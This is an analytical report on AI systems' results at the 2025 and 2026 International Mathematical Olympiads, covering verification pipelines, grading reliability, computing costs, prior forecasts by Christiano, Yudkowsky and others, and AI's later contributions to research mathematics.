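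Huang and Yang report an accuracy of about 85.7%, compared with 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% for the three models in MathArena's test. The 21.4% for Grok 4 corresponds to nine points, not the five that Balunovic and colleagues list. Huang and Yang's own figure equals 36 points out of 42, but five solved problems out of six would give 35 points, or 83.3%. They do not explain the extra point. The percentages also measure different things. MathArena averaged outside judges' scores over a fixed number of runs, while Huang and Yang ran their pipeline "some number of times" until it produced a solution.

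The first version of Huang and Yang's experiment also used hints, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinate geometry on Problem 2. When they later removed only the hints, the model still solved both problems but used more computation. The solutions from Grok 4 and GPT-5 used no hints either. These results support their view that the hints mainly shortened the search, but it's impossible to tell by how much without the number of runs or the amount of computation.

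Contamination, the presence of the problems or their solutions in the training data, is unlikely to explain the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which were released before the contest. GPT-5 was released afterwards, but Huang and Yang argue that any contamination would also have raised its score in MathArena's test, so the comparison is still fair. This is only partly convincing, because a model that can reproduce part of a solution from its training data may gain more from repeated attempts and corrections than one whose training data did not include it.

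A larger concern is that the researchers settled on parts of the method after the problems were public. The verifier existed well before the contest, but they could still choose the hints, the number of runs and when to stop while knowing what a correct solution looked like. Epoch AI noted that the researchers had not preregistered the experiment or had it independently verified.

The best answer to this concern comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, on which MathArena ran Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. The same model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. This result from a different contest doesn't confirm the five IMO solutions, but it shows that checking and revising can greatly improve a model's proofs on problems its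 developers had not seen. Checking and revising probably account for much of the gap between 13 points and 35 in July 2025.

A proof that a model accepts may still be wrong. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, also reported solving five of the six problems, using one copy of GPT-5 to write proofs and another to check them. They intended to confirm the proofs in Lean, but this took longer than they expected. The paper opens with a notice that none of its proofs should be treated as correct yet.

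### NVIDIA's official entry in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, AI developers could submit natural-language proofs for official grading. The gold cutoff fell to 29 points, and seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores.

| System (2026) | Score | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Official, as announced |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Official, as announced |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official |
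| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Unofficial: AI panel and human experts |
| Four systems tested by the investor Deedy Das | 42 each | Unofficial |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, tested by Cline | 30 | Unofficial, blind |

NVIDIA's entry is the best documented, because Moshkov and colleagues released the models, code, training data and submitted proofs. They used three versions of the company's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the public release, one with further training on examples of writing and checking proofs, and one with further reinforcement learning.

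In the first round, each version wrote 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, which suggested different strategies, such as starting with lemmas or looking for counterexamples. That made 384 attempts per problem. The two specially trained versions then each judged every proof eight times, and a proof passed only if they judged it complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the system took up to 16 of the best proofs, attached the criticisms, and generated 192 revised attempts. It could continue for up to eight rounds. Finally, all three versions scored the remaining candidates out of seven, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

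The official graders gave seven points each for Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, and one point each for Problems 3 and 6. The four full solutions earned 28 points, so the system needed the two points from Problems 3 and 6, which it had not solved, to reach gold level.

The run generated 2.31 billion tokens and used about 4,800 hours of computing on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or about 530 chips running for the full nine hours of the contest. Much of this proved unnecessary, because the system had chosen all six submissions within 100 minutes of the start of each session, after 707 million tokens and 1,464 chip-hours. Finding the submitted proof took 12 chip-hours for Problem 1 but 479 for Problem 2. OpenAI and Google disclosed no comparable figures in 2025, so these are the clearest indication of how much computing a gold-level run can do within the time limit.

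At the deadline, the system's own verifier estimated the total at about 32 points, two more than the official score. A separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the proofs afterwards and reached almost the same total. Both gave too many points for Problems 3 and 6. The verifier had not passed either proof, so its mistake was to give too much credit for incomplete work. Models from four companies made the same mistake, which suggests that adding more AI judges would not reliably have corrected it.

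Moshkov and colleagues also tested their acceptance rule on 300 proofs, mostly for difficult problems, using the outside jury's verdict as the standard. The rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring 14 favourable judgments instead of 16 would have accepted 17% of the incorrect proofs. One proof that the rule accepted was worthless because it relied on a false symmetry, yet all three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in every judgment. Huang and Yang's five passes could also all accept a wrong proof, since they came from a single model.

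The team left the system running after the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours of searching, it found a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven. Its attempt at Problem 3 did not improve.

### Perfect scores in 2026

Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, each announced a perfect score in the week after the contest. According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report published by GMA News, companies had to submit their solutions within a time limit and received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions.

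Richard Chen (2026) writes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was a test version and the lightest of three models in its family. Xiaohongshu promised to release it openly. Neither article gives the amount of computing used or the number of attempts, so Tao's objection to comparing AI systems with contestants applies to these scores as much as to the 2025 scores.

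These early reports mention no entry from Google or OpenAI. Either company may still have taken part, since Agence France-Presse expected that other developers might announce results later.

The unofficial perfect scores came from people who ran the problems themselves. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that four systems had each scored 42: one from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, one from the start-up Axiom Math, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A LinkedIn post is weak evidence that all 24 proofs were correct, and the reliability of the scores depends heavily on who graded them.

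Anthropic gave much more detail in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports its tests of the model. The model had no tools and no surrounding pipeline. It wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, judged all 24 correct. A solution counted as correct only if all three judges agreed. NVIDIA's experience shows why such a panel is not enough, but Anthropic also had human experts grade one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and they gave each seven points.

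Reliability improved considerably in a year. In 2025, MathArena's judge thought the public models' proofs would score below 10% without selection from 32 attempts. A year later, Opus 5 needed no selection, although it had to redo one solution with less thinking after reaching its output limit.

The cost of a gold-level score also fell. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a post by the coding-tool maker Cline, reports a blind-graded test of eight models on the 2026 problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 points for 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. In MathArena's test on the 2025 problems, GPT-5 had scored 16 points at about $54 per run. But Cline was looking for the cheapest possible gold, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared the cutoff by one point in a single run, which does not show that it would do so again.

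## Forecasts made before the result, and predictions drawn from it

Most people who estimated the odds beforehand thought AI would probably miss gold level in 2025. Their estimates of its chances ranged from about 2% in one group in 2022 to just under 50% shortly before the contest. After the result, mathematicians and AI researchers disagreed about what it meant for research mathematics, and later events have settled part of that disagreement.

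### The 2022 tournament

The lowest estimates came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, and experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear risk. They made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

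| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold level by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI on all four questions, and both were furthest off on the IMO. Across all 38 tournament questions with known answers by mid-2025, many of them about other subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Expecting little change works well on most questions of this kind, but not when progress in a technology suddenly speeds up.

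People close to the research also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled that his doctoral adviser had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a much easier test than the IMO, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known forecasts came from a November 2021 exchange between Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They were looking for a question on which their views of AI progress would lead to different predictions. Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs.

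Christiano (2022) recorded his and Yudkowsky's final forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

In a comment posted before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the outcome. The comment was on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events.

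| Christiano's condition | The runs of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| The developers choose the system before 15 July and do not adjust it after seeing the problems | No public sign of adjustment; both companies announced within a week of the exams |
| The system takes at most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Both companies reported this |
| The system submits one proof per problem, but may write many and choose its favourite | One proof each; neither company explained the choice |
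| Full solutions alone must reach the gold cutoff | Five full solutions, worth exactly the 35 points needed |
| The grading is defensible, even if the company does it | Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and coordinators graded Google's |

The ban on partial credit makes the test stricter than the IMO's own. NVIDIA's 2026 entry would have failed it because it needed partial credit to reach gold level.

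Christiano also had a rule for undisclosed running times. If developers would not say how long a system had run, and its design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume that it had taken too long. Both companies stated their times, so the rule did not apply. His terms set no limit on the amount of computing. A company could divide its computers among a hundred approaches, as long as an automated rule picked the answer, but it could not make a hundred separate attempts of 4.5 hours each and report the best. Neither company said how many attempts it had made, though Christiano had promised the benefit of the doubt to any attempt within a week of the contest that showed no clear sign of an earlier failure.

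Both runs reached gold on these terms. They would not have met the requirements of the IMO Grand Challenge, the public contest from which the two men took their time limits. It required developers to release the system as open source before the first exam. Yudkowsky had objected to that requirement in 2021 and said his 16% forecast was for the technical capability to exist by the end of 2025.

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was more accurate. He normally defined the hardest problem as Problem 6, which neither system solved in 2025. He had specified Problem 3 instead for any year in which Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3.

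He was less accurate about how AI would reach gold. He had worried most about a traditional theorem prover solving the more mechanical problems in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. He thought such a system could reach gold in 10–20% of years. Instead, language models reached it in 2025, when the cutoff was 35.

### What one question can show

Christiano proposed to score the forecasts in bits. The method compares the probabilities that two people gave to what happened and takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

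- If an AI reached gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit doubles the odds, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, provided the question was a fair test of their wider views, which Christiano doubted. He moved this calculation to a footnote after a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question. The reader suggested giving Yudkowsky 1.05 times his previous weight instead.

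The uneven rewards also make the question look more informative than it was. If 16% was exactly right, Yudkowsky's average gain would have been 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. He gained a whole bit only because something happened that he also considered unlikely. When a calibrated forecaster says 8%, the event still happens about once in twelve or thirteen forecasts, so a single miss can't show that 8% was unreasonable.

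By the same arithmetic, the tournament's experts beat the superforecasters by 1.9 bits on the IMO question, though the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, including human extinction. The IMO question is therefore a poor guide to whose views on the dangers of AI to trust. The four AI questions together are better evidence that forecasters as a group underestimated language models, although a single cause, faster progress in those models, probably explains much of all four misses.

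Christiano also wrote in 2022 how a gold would change his expectations. His probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt increase in AI abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the second slightly more than doubles them.

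These are large changes to make because of one contest, but he said he would make smaller ones in the same direction if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. That is what happened in 2025. By then he had also seen three more years of progress, including the silver-level result of 2024, so adding the full change to a 2025 estimate would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

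### Expectations just before the contest

The Manifold market's price was 69% in late July 2024, after Google DeepMind announced its silver-level score. An archived copy dated 12 July 2025, three days before the first exam, shows 45%, though that price may be older. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, according to a comment on Christiano's post.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, expected gold slightly later. In a March 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), the median forecast was 2026, and the middle half of the forecasts fell between 2025 and 2028. A 4 July 2025 copy of Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023) shows the medians for two related questions: January 2026 for a publicly available language model and June 2026 for an open-source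 system. The systems that reached gold level in July were neither publicly available nor open source, so they did not prove these forecasts wrong.

How surprising the result was depends on when the forecast was made. After the result, the X user JGalt posted a series of yearly median forecasts for the first AI gold: 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 as of 2023, and 2026 as of 2024. Most of the correction came between 2021 and 2022, and by 2025 the forecasts were off by about a year.

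The type of system that reached gold-medal level was more surprising than when it happened. Before the contest, a preview from Epoch AI pointed to AlphaProof as a reason that "the baseline is high" and warned that some results would generate hype without showing anything new. Greg Burnham, who wrote the preview, said afterwards that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

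### Predictions about research mathematics

Within days, people were using the result to predict what AI would do next. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, said the achievement suggested that AI was less than a year from helping mathematicians solve unsolved problems at the frontier of the field, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Jung had a stake in the result, since Google DeepMind lists him among the leads and key contributors of its 2025 IMO team. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI wrote that she would not be surprised if models were contributing to original research by the next year.

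Kevin Buzzard rejected the inference from olympiad success to research ability. He wrote that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. Olympiad problems need only school techniques, while research needs a deep understanding of modern ideas, and he called it "a big open question" whether AI would progress from solving the first to doing the second.

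Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, noted in remarks that Willison reproduced that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the obstacles to AI doing such research. He said some or all of them might soon be overcome, but answered "Obviously not" to his own question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon.

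Jung's prediction came true within the year. In May 2026, AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the conjecture had been open for 80 years. In the same month, according to Lean's timeline, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to its 2024 system, had autonomously solved nine of Erdős's problems.

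Larger results followed in the autumn. In September, an OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that it was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

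The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that both the formal statement and the proof were correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard had set out the communities' four checks eight days before the proof appeared.

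### Whether the olympiad result was good evidence

Buzzard objected mainly to the reasoning behind the prediction, which could be unsound even if the prediction was correct. AI was already contributing to research before the 2025 contest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. AlphaEvolve works by repeatedly rewriting computer programs and keeping the better ones, so these results did not depend on writing olympiad proofs in prose. Jung may also have known about unpublished work at Google, in which case his forecast had more support than the public result alone could provide.

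The olympiad result showed that a language model could keep a long argument free of errors without a proof checker to correct it. Doubts about this ability had been a good reason to expect little help from AI with research, so the result is fair evidence for Jung's prediction that mathematicians would soon be using AI on open problems.

The IMO result was much weaker evidence that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would follow. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and by his own account he chose the two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting before Claude "began to leave me in awe". An expert therefore supplied some of the long-term planning that Litt thought AI lacked. Lean dealt with the problem of checking the proof. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, so human graders like those of July 2025 would have been of little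 use. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement anticipated this better than the individual forecasts did, predicting that systems combining natural language with verified reasoning in formal languages would become invaluable to mathematicians.

Buzzard's distinction between solving a problem and understanding modern mathematics also still applies, though in a different form. He said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must give people insight to count as a proof. That dispute is about what mathematicians should value, not whether the hypothesis is true. Still, AI settled the most famous question in the field before it could help a research mathematician understand something in the sense Buzzard meant.

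People who knew about the olympiad scores still did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, even after sixteen months of further evidence that included perfect olympiad scores. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had attempted the hypothesis and failed, although it improved a longstanding result on a related question. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. He adds that many of them do not update their numbers continuously, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude had put the chance of a proof within a particular 40-day window at 0.05%. Forecasters had underestimated AI mathematics before, so their surprise does not prove that there were no signs.
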